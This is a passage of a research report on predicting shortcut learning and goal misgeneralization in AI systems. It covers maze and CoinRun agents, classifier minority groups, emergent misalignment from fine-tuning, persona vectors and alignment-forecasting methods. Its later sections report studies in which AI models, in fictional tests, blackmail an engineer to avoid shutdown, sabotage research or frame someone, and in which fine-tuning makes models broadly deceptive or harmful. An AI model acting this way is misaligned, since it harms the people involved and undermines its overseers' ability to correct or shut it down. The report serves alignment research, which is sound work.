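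| With artificial images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

If the third object made up half of the episodes, adding it would reduce the normalized mutual information from 1 to 0.4. Adding the artificial images would reduce it to zero, because every object would appear from both viewpoints, but they worked less well. This may be because artificial images differ from real ones in ways that a viewpoint label does not record.

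No one has labelled all the relevant factors in Open X-Embodiment, so Xing and colleagues measured variety from the images. They used pretrained networks to turn the first image of each episode into a list of numbers. They defined the similarity of two images as e^(−t × d²), where d is the distance between their lists and t sets how close two images must be to count as similar. A sub-dataset's diversity is 1 divided by the average similarity of its images. It is 1 if all the images are identical, and about 10 if they fall into ten equally common and very different groups of near-identical images. By this measure, the 27 robot sub-datasets were much less diverse than common image datasets, and they hardly overlapped with one another.

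These figures show that the collection has the structure in which shortcuts arise, but the researchers did not determine which cues policies trained on the full collection use. They also could not measure how much important factors such as object positions vary. The theory assumes that task and viewpoint are independent within each sub-dataset, which they found is not true of some sub-datasets.

### Choosing which statistics to compute

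Association tests and probes need the least prior knowledge, so a forecaster can use them first to find candidate cues, then apply the other statistics to the strongest ones.

| Statistic | What it requires | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Association between an attribute and the label (Cramér's V, mutual information) | A record of the attribute for each case | Unrecorded cues; whether a cue is core or shortcut |
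| Partial-input probe | A fragment that should not determine the label | Cues that matter only in combination; whether the full model can or will use the fragment |
| Information that the shortcut adds to the core cue | Separate measurements of both cues | Shortcuts that are redundant with the core cue; errors in measuring the core cue |
| Shortcut's unique information | Separate measurements of both cues, and enough cases to estimate their relation to the label | Full redundancy, as in CoinRun; differences between datasets in how hard the core cue is to learn |
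| Normalized mutual information between relevant and irrelevant factors | Labels for both kinds of factor | Factors that nobody labelled; which factor the model finds easier to use |
| Diversity and overlap of sub-datasets | Division into sub-datasets, and a pretrained network to compare images | Which specific cue is the shortcut; links between factors within a sub-dataset |

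## Counting the training situations that separate proxy from goal

Separating situations are cases in which the proxy and the goal require different behaviour. The separating share, α, is their fraction of the training data. In CoinRun, α was 0 in the levels where the agents learned to run right, so nothing penalized an agent for ignoring the coin. Counting separating situations could have warned a forecaster about this. In Waterbirds, α is 5%, or 240 images.

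### What a small share permits

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues analysed how α affects trained agents in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They treat an environment as a collection of levels. Each level is one complete set-up, such as a maze with its walls, a piece of cheese and a starting point for a mouse. A level is *non-separating* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the goal. It is *C-separating* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible return on the goal by more than C. (Return is total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less.)

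Suppose the goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy is to reach the top-left corner. A maze with the cheese elsewhere usually separates the proxy from the goal, but not if walls seal the cheese off, because then every policy, including going to the corner, earns no reward. About 7% of the mazes that the researchers generated with randomly placed cheese were unsolvable in this way, so a count based only on the cheese's position slightly overstates α.

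A shift is dangerous when separating levels are rare in training but common in deployment, where their share is β. The paper's first theorem covers training that maximizes average return and ends within ε of the best possible average. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and α ≤ ε, at least one policy within this margin pursues the proxy optimally in deployment and loses more than βC there.

With α = 0.01, a policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses nothing on 99% of the training levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most 0.01. Training that only gets within 0.01 of the best average can therefore still produce this policy. If 90% of deployment levels are separating and the policy loses more than 0.5 on each of them, its average loss in deployment exceeds 0.45.

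An α above ε does not guarantee safety either, because the proxy's average loss across all training levels is α times its average loss on separating levels. If its average loss on separating levels is only 0.2, α can reach 5% before its average loss across all levels reaches 0.01.

The theorem shows only that misgeneralization is possible. Policies that pursue the intended goal also come within ε of the best average, and the theorem doesn't establish which policy training produces, which depends partly on how available each cue is. A forecaster also rarely knows ε, although longer training should reduce it.

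### Thresholds in four games

To find out how large α has to be in practice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games based on earlier ones by Langosco and colleagues. They varied the share of separating levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on separating levels. Under ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed mixture, agents pursued the proxy until α reached roughly the share in the last column.

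| Game | Non-separating levels | Separating levels | Proxy | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | Go to the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | Go to the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys | 10% |

The agents that failed these tests were still capable. They did well on non-separating levels, and on separating levels they reached the corner or the dish, or collected more keys than they could use.

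In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, or about 2,000 of the default 100,000, greatly improved the agents' pursuit of it, and that larger shares helped more. The maze agents met new levels throughout training, about 1.6 million in 200 million steps if each level lasted for one batch of 128 steps. At α = 1%, roughly 16,000 of those were separating levels, which was still too few in Cheese in the Corner. A threshold expressed as a count therefore transfers between games no better than one expressed as a share.

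The amount of reward lost to each mistake may explain part of the difference. Reaching the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes there first loses the whole reward. A mouse that visits the corner first can still reach the cheese, and a 50-step detour reduces its discounted reward by only about 5%. Unnecessary trips for keys can also reduce the reward only slightly. No one has tested this explanation directly.

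Availability also matters. The agents received each maze as a stack of grids, six showing the dish and one showing the cheese. When a single grid showed the dish, ordinary training was fairly robust even at small α. Adding copies of that grid made training much more likely to fail, although the share of separating levels and the dish's validity stayed the same.

The length of training also matters. In Cheese on a Dish with α = 0.1%, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish when training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. At lower values of α, extra training helped less and less, even up to 1.5 billion steps.

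Finally, separating levels can be too similar to each other. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a square region around the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. If all cells are equally likely, even a two-by-two region puts the cheese outside the exact corner three quarters of the time. Yet the agents continued to use location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Such levels penalize "go to the exact corner" but hardly penalize "go to that part of the maze", so α must be calculated separately for each version of the proxy.

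These results do not support a universal threshold. A share of separating cases well below 1% is a serious warning sign, since ordinary training failed at that level in the standard versions of all three mazes. Between 1% and 10%, the outcome varied by game. A larger share is reassuring only if the separating cases are varied and mistakes in them substantially reduce reward.

### Training on the levels with the most regret

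A training method can look for separating levels and use them more often instead of accepting a fixed α. *Regret* is the best possible return on a level minus the return that the current policy gets. A *minimax regret* policy minimizes its regret under the mixture of levels that is worst for it. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) turned this objective into a training method in which a program called the adversary selects or builds levels to maximize the agent's regret.

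The second theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows why this should help. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its return in deployment is within ε of the best possible, whatever α and β are. The policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy is optimal on every level and the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the one in deployment. A mouse that always goes to the corner cannot meet this standard, because the adversary would give it mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

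The guarantee holds only if the adversary can produce the levels that matter and the reward is correct in them. It is also weaker when the agent cannot tell which level it is in, because some regret may then be unavoidable. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) found in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that an adversary can keep choosing levels whose regret cannot be reduced, so learning stalls even though the agent could still improve on other levels. They propose a refined objective that continues to improve performance on those levels.

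Choosing the levels with the lowest return would not work as well. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it in Cheese in the Corner, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the selected levels for most training mixtures. An unsolvable maze always has a low return, but its regret is zero.

In practice, methods have to find high-regret levels and estimate their regret. The researchers tested two such methods. The simpler one stores levels with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to those levels. In the main experiments, these edits could produce more separating levels from existing ones but could not turn a non-separating level into a separating one.

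Both methods usually raised the proportion of separating levels well above α. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method generalized correctly at α = 1%, where ordinary training failed. When ACCEL used each level's exact best return, calculated by a search algorithm, it was robust in all three games at every positive α tested, down to 0.001%.

The exact best return is rarely available, so the practical estimator uses the highest return that any agent has achieved on the level during training. In Keys and Chests, agents seldom did well by chance on separating levels, because these contained few chests. The highest recorded return was therefore too low, and the estimated regret was too small. Suppose the best possible return on a level is 2.9, the highest recorded return is 1.5 and the current policy averages 1.4. The true regret is 1.5, but the estimate is 0.1. With this estimator,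 ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) similarly reports that common estimates of regret correlate with the agent's success rate and not with regret, so agents spend much of their training on levels they have already mastered. It proposes training instead on levels that the agent sometimes solves. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) gives the score for a level as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, so the score is highest, at 0.25, when p = 0.5. This could be a poor way to find separating levels, because an agent that firmly pursues the proxy almost never solves them, and a level with a 1% success rate scores only about 0.01.

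In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) propose an estimate that identifies difficult levels better than earlier estimates do. They did not test it on proxies, so a forecaster should check how many separating levels a method using it selects before relying on that method to correct a low α.

### Minority groups in classifiers

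In supervised learning, separating cases are usually called minority examples, and α is their share of the training data. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied how the effect of α depends on model size. They reweighted the training loss so that each group counted equally, however few examples it had.

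Larger models then did better on average but worse on the worst group. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognize blond hair, and gender was the shortcut. The smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit every training image exceeded 60%. In simulations, the harm grew with the majority's share and with how clear the shortcut was relative to the core cue. When the groups were equal in size, larger models did better on the worst group.

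Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues explain this by the number of examples a model has to memorize. Suppose there are 3,000 training cases, 10% of them separating, and a noisy core cue that gives the wrong answer 16% of the time. A model that uses a perfectly readable shortcut must memorize 300 exceptions, while one that uses the core cue must memorize 480. If training favours memorizing less, the model learns the shortcut. When the separating share, α, is 20%, the shortcut has 600 exceptions, so the model learns the core cue instead. The threshold is therefore the core cue's error rate, but only if the two cues are equally easy to learn.

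Reweighting does little for a model that can memorize its training data, because its training loss is close to zero on every group regardless of the weights. Discarding majority examples works better. Large networks trained on a balanced 3.4% of the CelebA data had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

Two experiments that discarded Waterbirds images suggest that both the share and the number of minority examples matter. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues cut all four groups to the size of the smallest, 56 images. This reduced the minority examples from 240 to 112 but raised their share, α, from 5% to 50%, and large models then matched or outperformed the best small models trained on all the data. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), LaBonte, Hill and colleagues instead discarded landbirds at random until there were as many landbirds as waterbirds. This also left about 112 minority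 examples, but α stayed at 5%, and worst-group accuracy fell. The experiments used different networks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Increasing model size does not by itself hurt worst-group accuracy. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that, without reweighting, larger models did no worse on the worst group, and larger pretrained models did consistently better on Waterbirds. LaBonte and colleagues also found that larger pretrained models generally helped, but only with a suitable method of balancing the classes. On CelebA and a collection of online comments, sampling the rarer class more often or giving it more weight worked at first, but worst-group accuracy collapsed as training continued. They attribute this to overfitting the few minority examples in the rarer class.

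Theory suggests that a large dataset does not help if α is small enough. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small network trained on a task where the core cue depends on a combination of two inputs, while the shortcut can be read directly. The network has enough data to learn the core cue if the shortcut is absent. But with the shortcut present, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as the problem grows and the minority share shrinks towards zero.

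### Estimating the share for a suspected proxy

A forecaster who suspects a proxy should first write it as a rule that gives an answer or action for every case. In a game, this could be a scripted player that always goes to the corner. The forecaster then compares the rule with the intended behaviour on a random sample of training cases, recording how often they differ and how much worse the rule does when they do. If none of 300 cases separates them, the fraction of training cases that do, α, is probably below 1%, since the upper 95% confidence limit is about 3 divided by the sample size. Showing that α is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases, none of which separates them.

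When separating cases are rare, an automatic detector can narrow the search. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trained a network on Waterbirds until it fitted the data, then blurred each training image and checked whether the network changed its answer. The idea is that the network classifies most images by a shared rule but memorizes the exceptions, and that memorized answers are more likely to change when the image is blurred. The detector flagged 462 images, of which 169 were minority examples, and missed another 71 minority examples.

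The share of flagged images is therefore 9.6%, nearly twice the true α. People can correct this by checking random samples of both flagged and unflagged images:

α ≈ (share flagged × fraction of these that separate) + (share unflagged × fraction of these that separate)

For Waterbirds, this is 0.096 × 0.366 + 0.904 × 0.016, or about 5%. Checking 100 flagged and 400 unflagged images would give a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for 500 images chosen at random. The detector needs a trained network, so before the main run a forecaster would have to use a smaller trial model. Kumar tested it on one dataset with one training run, so checking the unflagged images is particularly important. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) describes another way to find candidates, by looking for examples whose network features are far from their class average.

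The forecaster can then multiply α by the average performance lost by following the proxy in a separating case. If the result is smaller than the gap between the model's training performance and the best achievable performance, training has not ruled out the proxy. Each candidate proxy needs its own estimate, because the same data may often separate one proxy from the goal but never separate another.

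### When the share is zero

If α is zero, a policy that pursues the proxy can be exactly optimal in training, so longer training cannot rule it out. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result for honesty. A model may learn to simulate the process that evaluates its answers instead of learning to be honest, even if every evaluation in training is correct.

The best remedy is to create separating cases and give them correct labels or rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a version of ACCEL whose edits could also move the cheese or change the number of keys and chests. It prevented misgeneralization even when the original training levels had an α of zero. The designers had to let the program vary the right features, but they didn't have to identify the proxy. To raise α from 0 to 10% in a dataset of 1,000 cases, a designer would need to add 111 separating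 cases, preferably varied enough to rule out similar proxies too.

If no one can create situations that separate the proxy from the goal, the forecast depends on the learner's biases. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young trained maze agents to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, so either feature identified the goal. When they offered the agents pairs of other objects, shape generally influenced the choice more than colour. But Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, and it chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A preference found in one kind of agent may therefore not apply to another.

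Earlier training also matters. Brown and Young's agents continued to value features of their first goal after training on a second, and the features they already valued made it harder for them to learn new ones. The researchers could predict many of the agents' choices with a simple model of how the value of each feature changes during training, but they fitted this model to the behaviour of similar agents, and a forecaster may not have such agents to study. In that case, it is safer to restrict deployment to situations where proxy and goal still agree, or to have the system ask a person for help when a situation is unfamiliar.

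## Predicting what a language model will take from its fine-tuning data

Developers turn a language model into an assistant by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. These examples contain many unintended correlations. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) could trace some odd habits of Tülu 3, an open assistant model, to their source because its developers had released its training data. For instance, the model sometimes writes code in response to requests that use formal vocabulary but have nothing to do with programming. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of these uses come from one set of coding exercises, so the word has a validity of roughly 85% as a cue that the user wants code.

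In Waterbirds, a forecaster can name the two main cues before training. A fine-tuning set offers no short list of cues to start from, because the cue may be a tone, a question format or a type of request. Murray and colleagues had a language model describe ten features of each prompt and ten of each response, and sorted the prompt features into 25,000 clusters. Even then, they started from a known failure and looked for the features that went with it. The intended lesson is also less clear than in Waterbirds, where every image has a correct label, because fine-tuning examples show that a behaviour should occur but rarely show where it should stop.

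Text also implies a speaker, so a model that learns to give a certain kind of answer may learn the character of someone who would give it, and show that character on unrelated topics.

### Questions about inventions

Tülu 3 sometimes denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its training data include about 11,000 prompts that teach it to push back against the user. About 250 of them ask about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the correct response rejects the premise. None of these 250 prompts distinguishes a model that rejects only false premises from one that rejects every question in this format, because both would always be right.

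Murray and colleagues retrained the model with different numbers of these examples and of similar questions about real inventions. Removing the false inventions or adding real ones made the model less likely to reject true facts, and every version still rejected over 90% of the false ones. This is direct evidence that separating examples can change what a language model learns. However, leaving out the whole collection of 11,000 also made the model reject true facts less often, an influence that counting only the invention questions would have missed.

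Formatting can be a cue too. In one of Tülu 3's maths collections, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other maths data. In the same collection, 65% of the responses use a Python library that the finished model cannot run. Adding LaTeX to other maths questions, without changing the problems, made the model use the library 50% more often and reduced its accuracy, because the model made up the library's output.

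### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on the narrow task of writing code with security holes made it misbehave in unrelated conversations. They called this emergent misalignment. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Betley discovered it by chance, after taking a model trained for a different experiment and asking it about its alignment. Other researchers have since produced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. In a typical test, the fine-tuned model answers open-ended questions outside its training topic, and a second language model judges the answers.

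If every fine-tuning example is bad medical advice, the data fit a narrow lesson ("give bad medical advice") and a broad one ("be harmful") equally well, so the outcome depends on the learner's biases. *Where is the Mind?* suggests that shifting the model towards a harmful character it can already represent is the more efficient solution. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some support, as it found that internal directions for character traits form early in pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, and still influence the finished assistant. The broad lesson may therefore be more available to the model than the narrow one, but this is an inference, since neither paper compared how available the two lessons are.

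Fine-tuning data can make a model misaligned even when the data are not harmful. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) had a model write wrong answers to questions about maths, trivia, cooking and sports, then rewrite each answer three times, making it more wrong each time. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each level. In maths, the share of unrelated questions that received misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the most absurd. In all four domains, the less the model had believed the answers before training, the more misaligned it became, with correlations above 0.8. A forecaster can measure this disbelief before fine-tuning.

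A second experiment kept the false claim the same and changed only how the data presented it. For each of 12 facts from the news, the researchers generated two sets of false answers. They generated the first by instructing the model to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false, and the second by describing a world in which it was true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning, so the model trained only on the questions and answers. The first set caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

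The researchers also used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to estimate how strongly each fine-tuned model still represented the true fact. With the first set, this estimate correlated at 0.96 with misalignment. They suggest that asserting something the model does not believe causes the misalignment. But the two sets differ in wording too, and the researchers did not change the model's belief separately from the text. The probe also requires the fine-tuned model, so it cannot forecast the effect of fine-tuning.

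Text filters gave almost no warning. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any false-fact dataset, and a language model that scored text for harm flagged at most 1.2%. The same filters flagged 76% to 99% of the examples in datasets of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to read character traits from a model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. Later papers that use the method describe how to extract a vector:

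1. For a trait such as sycophancy, a language model writes pairs of instructions, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses five pairs for each of 240 traits.
2. The model under study answers the same questions under both kinds of instruction. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses 20 questions per trait.
3. A second model scores the answers. *Persona Matters* keeps only those that score at least 50 out of 100 for both the intended trait and coherence.
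4. At each layer, the researchers average the activations over the words of the answers and subtract one group's average from the other's:

v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

Researchers can check that the vector represents the trait by adding a multiple of v to the model's activations while it writes. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) does this for 53 traits at strengths up to 2.5.

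The next step is to apply the vector to a dataset. For each training example, with prompt x and answer y, the untrained model writes its own answer y′. The example's projection difference is

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where a is the average activation over the answer and the dot measures how far the difference points along v. Averaging over the examples gives a score for the dataset. Suppose that two sets of flattering answers both score 5 along the sycophancy vector. If the model's own answers would score 1 on the first set of prompts and 4.5 on the second, the projection differences are 4 and 0.5. The first dataset should therefore change the model more, because the model already flatters people on the second.

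According to Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, the original work found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a vector and how strongly the model then showed the trait. That movement can't be measured until the model is trained, but the projection difference can serve as a forecast.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, explain what this forecast leaves out. They start from an influence function, which estimates how giving one training example more weight would change a behaviour. For a persona vector, it is

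influence = ∇f_v · H⁻¹∇L

where ∇f_v describes how changes in the parameters affect activity along v on a test prompt, ∇L describes how they affect the loss on the training example, and H is the curvature of the training loss. Ignoring the curvature, and ignoring how the network relates the two inputs, reduces this to approximately the projection difference. One would therefore expect the forecast to be weakest when the training topic is far from the test.

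Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models on four datasets, each half flawed and half benign, then ranked the examples, removed the worst and trained again. Projection methods worked well for bad medical advice and misaligned opinions. On maths mistakes, the projection difference was less reliable than influence functions, and a simpler filter that scores only the training answer, v · a(x, y), sometimes failed completely. However, projection was much faster, taking 142 seconds to score 1,000 examples compared with about 1,160 for influence functions, and it does not require a fine-tuned model.

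The simpler filter did well on a real collection of assistant conversations. Fine-tuning on the whole collection raised a model's "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the filter rated safest gave a score of 0.8, with the same ability to follow instructions. All of these scores are low, though, and this result came from the best of many settings.

Persona vectors could not predict which of the two sets of false news would do more harm. Both sets scored higher than matched true data on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, but about the same as each other. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues conclude that the vectors detect falsehood but do not predict how much misalignment it will cause. The vectors also detect only traits that someone has chosen in advance.

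Steering with a persona vector does not always change behavior in the expected direction either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a model away from the misaligned persona during full fine-tuning raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%. The result comes from a single training run per condition on a fairly small model.

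### Simulating the effect of a dataset

Another approach is to simulate fine-tuning without changing the model's parameters. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) run the model on the training examples before fine-tuning and average its activations at the last token of each example. They then add a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answers test questions, and treat its answers as the forecast. They tested this on data that shift a model's preferences without appearing to mention them. A keyword search and a language model reading the data detected nothing.

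| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close, but the one for Reagan was far too low. The New York forecast was in the wrong direction. That preference fell, but it fell even further, to 0.8%, after fine-tuning on ordinary data, so much of the fall may come from fine-tuning itself and not from the biased data. The figures also overstate the forecasts' accuracy, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of multiples and reported the best result.

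### Having a language model read the data

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, wrote a larger test of over 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures such as deception and sycophancy. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a given failure, by more than benign fine-tuning would. They measured the failures by having the models answer multiple-choice questions.

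Leading language models forecast poorly when simply asked for a probability. Their AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. AUROC is the chance of rating a case where the failure emerged above one where it didn't. Models that forecast their own behaviour scored 0.448.

A forecaster that combined four signals in a logistic regression reached 0.801:

- how often the failure emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs
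- how coherently the dataset pushes towards that failure, as judged by a language model that inspects the data
- how strongly it pushes towards misbehaviour of any kind
- how often the model showed the failure before fine-tuning

The regression relied mainly on the third signal, which correlated at 0.79 with the number of failures that emerged. The model's record before fine-tuning had little predictive value. This suggests that the character implied by the data predicts failures better than the data's topic does.

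The forecaster is useful but far from precise. Its mean squared error was 0.134, compared with 0.172 for always forecasting 22%, the approximate share of test cases that were positive. The tests used models and datasets that it had not trained on, but every dataset was small, usually 1,000 examples, and the study covered only supervised fine-tuning.

They also used its signals to remove examples from a real dataset that had already passed a content filter. Models trained on the remaining examples usually did better on the multiple-choice questions. In open-ended audits of GPT-4.1, training on the filtered data raised the misalignment score by 0.09 and training on the full data raised it by 0.13, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

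### Predicting one topic from another

A small trial run can improve the forecast. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic advice on one topic and measured how often they did so on others. For each pair of topics, the rates roughly followed a line:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic)

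Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For example, if a is −1 and b is 0.5, rates of 10%, 50% and 84% on the training topic correspond to 5%, 16% and 31% on the new one.

Models of different families and sizes largely shared the same line. When the researchers predicted each model's results from those of the others, the line explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. One model was a clear exception on some topics. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so these changes could reduce the spread of a trait only by weakening the trait in training. Restricting fine-tuning to the last few layers made the line less steep for unsafe advice, but not for sycophancy, which spread almost completely.

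This method needs the rate from a fine-tuned model, so the data alone are not enough. The result can also depend on how the model is fine-tuned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports Drake and Eberstadt's finding that low-rank fine-tuning, which trains small additions to the network, activated a misaligned persona when the data were insecure code, while full fine-tuning on the same data did not. Mukherjee and colleagues found similar lines for the two methods, but they trained on openly bad advice. A forecaster should therefore run a trial with the planned fine-tuning method and similar data.

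### Teaching Claude Why

The same questions arise when developers want a model to apply a lesson beyond its training examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, and averaged results from three such tests, covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

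| Fine-tuning data | Size (tokens) | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched the best test-like data with 1/28 as many tokens and transferred better. Training on dilemmas like the test lowered the test score but did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, where the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

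In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, together with stories about AIs that behave well. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In further tests, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

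Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand why these methods work. They worked mainly with two sizes of Claude model and Anthropic's own tests, and other developers may get different results.

### Do separating examples, diversity and redundancy explain the results?

The test-like training may have transferred poorly because its data lacked examples that separate a narrow rule from a general ethical principle. Each transcript shows an AI declining a temptation in a similar kind of scenario, so "decline in scenarios like this" fits the data as well as the principle does. The advice data favour the principle, because the narrow rule barely covers how to advise a person who faces a dilemma. This explanation is an inference, because the researchers did not test which rule each model had learned.

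This idea does not explain the fall from 15% to 3%. The AI declines the temptation in both sets and only its reasons differ, so its actions don't help distinguish between any more of the rules a model might learn. One could extend the idea by counting the reasons as part of the required behaviour, since a model that had learned only to ignore temptation would not reproduce them. The advice data also support this extension. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

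The best evidence for diversity comes from a separate experiment. Nearly all of Claude's earlier training against harmful behaviour had consisted of chats in which the model had no tools, such as programs it could call. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to some of these chats and left the users' requests unchanged. The model then improved somewhat faster on the dilemmas, even though the tools were useless for the requests. Perhaps the presence of tools had served as a cue that the safety lessons did not apply, much as robots had used the camera's viewpoint as a cue for which task to do. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Linking either result to shortcut learning is an inference. No one measured the diversity of the advice data, so it is unclear how much diversity contributed to that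 data's success.

The constitution documents and stories fit this framework least well, since they resemble general pretraining text rather than sample responses for the model to imitate. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that when safety training does not cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. The documents may therefore act more like a change to the model's prior than like additional separating examples.

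Redundancy is most relevant to emergent misalignment, where the narrow and broad lessons both fit all the training data. Mixing in good answers on other topics seems to separate the two lessons only partly. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe a study by Dubiński and others (2026) that tested this kind of mixing, as well as later fine-tuning on benign data. After either treatment, general tests no longer showed the misalignment, but it still appeared when prompts resembled the original training context. The added examples seem to have ruled out "misbehave everywhere" but not "misbehave when the prompt looks like this". A forecaster therefore needs to check for good examples that share the flawed data's topic, format and tone, because other good examples may only teach the model when to behave well.

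## Testing the prediction on shifted data

Once a model exists, a forecaster can test whether it follows the predicted cue by using cases where that cue and the intended goal call for different answers. If a network relies on the background in the Waterbirds dataset, it will misclassify landbirds as waterbirds more often when they are pictured on water, where the background contradicts the correct label, than on land.

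### Screening with counter-evidence

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) turn this comparison into a statistical test. They studied two pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, after training them on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. Each pair is labelled as entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction or neutral.

A language model proposed 625 surface patterns as candidate cues, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. The researchers removed duplicates and faulty code, checked which patterns were associated with a particular label in one part of the data and again in another, and kept ten. One of the ten is a negation word such as "not" or "never" in the second sentence, which is associated with the label "contradiction".

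The screen for each pattern uses only pairs whose correct label is *not* the one that the pattern suggests. It compares how often the model gives the suggested label when the pattern is present and when it is absent. Suppose that 100 pairs contain a negation word but are not contradictions, and the model calls 20 of them contradictions. It makes the same mistake on 40 of 400 pairs without a negation word. The rates are 20% and 10%, and the overall rate is 12%. If negation made no difference, the standard error of the gap would be

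√(0.12 × 0.88 × (1/100 + 1/400)) = 0.036

The gap of 0.10 is 2.75 standard errors, above the 1.64 needed for significance at the 5% level in a one-sided test. With a quarter as many pairs and the same rates, it would be 1.38 standard errors and the test would be inconclusive. With hundreds of thousands of pairs, even a trivial gap would be significant, so the forecaster should record the gap's size as well as its significance.

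Ravuru and Srivastava run the screen on the training data. Using held-out data is safer, because a network that has memorized its training examples can get them right even where the cue misleads.

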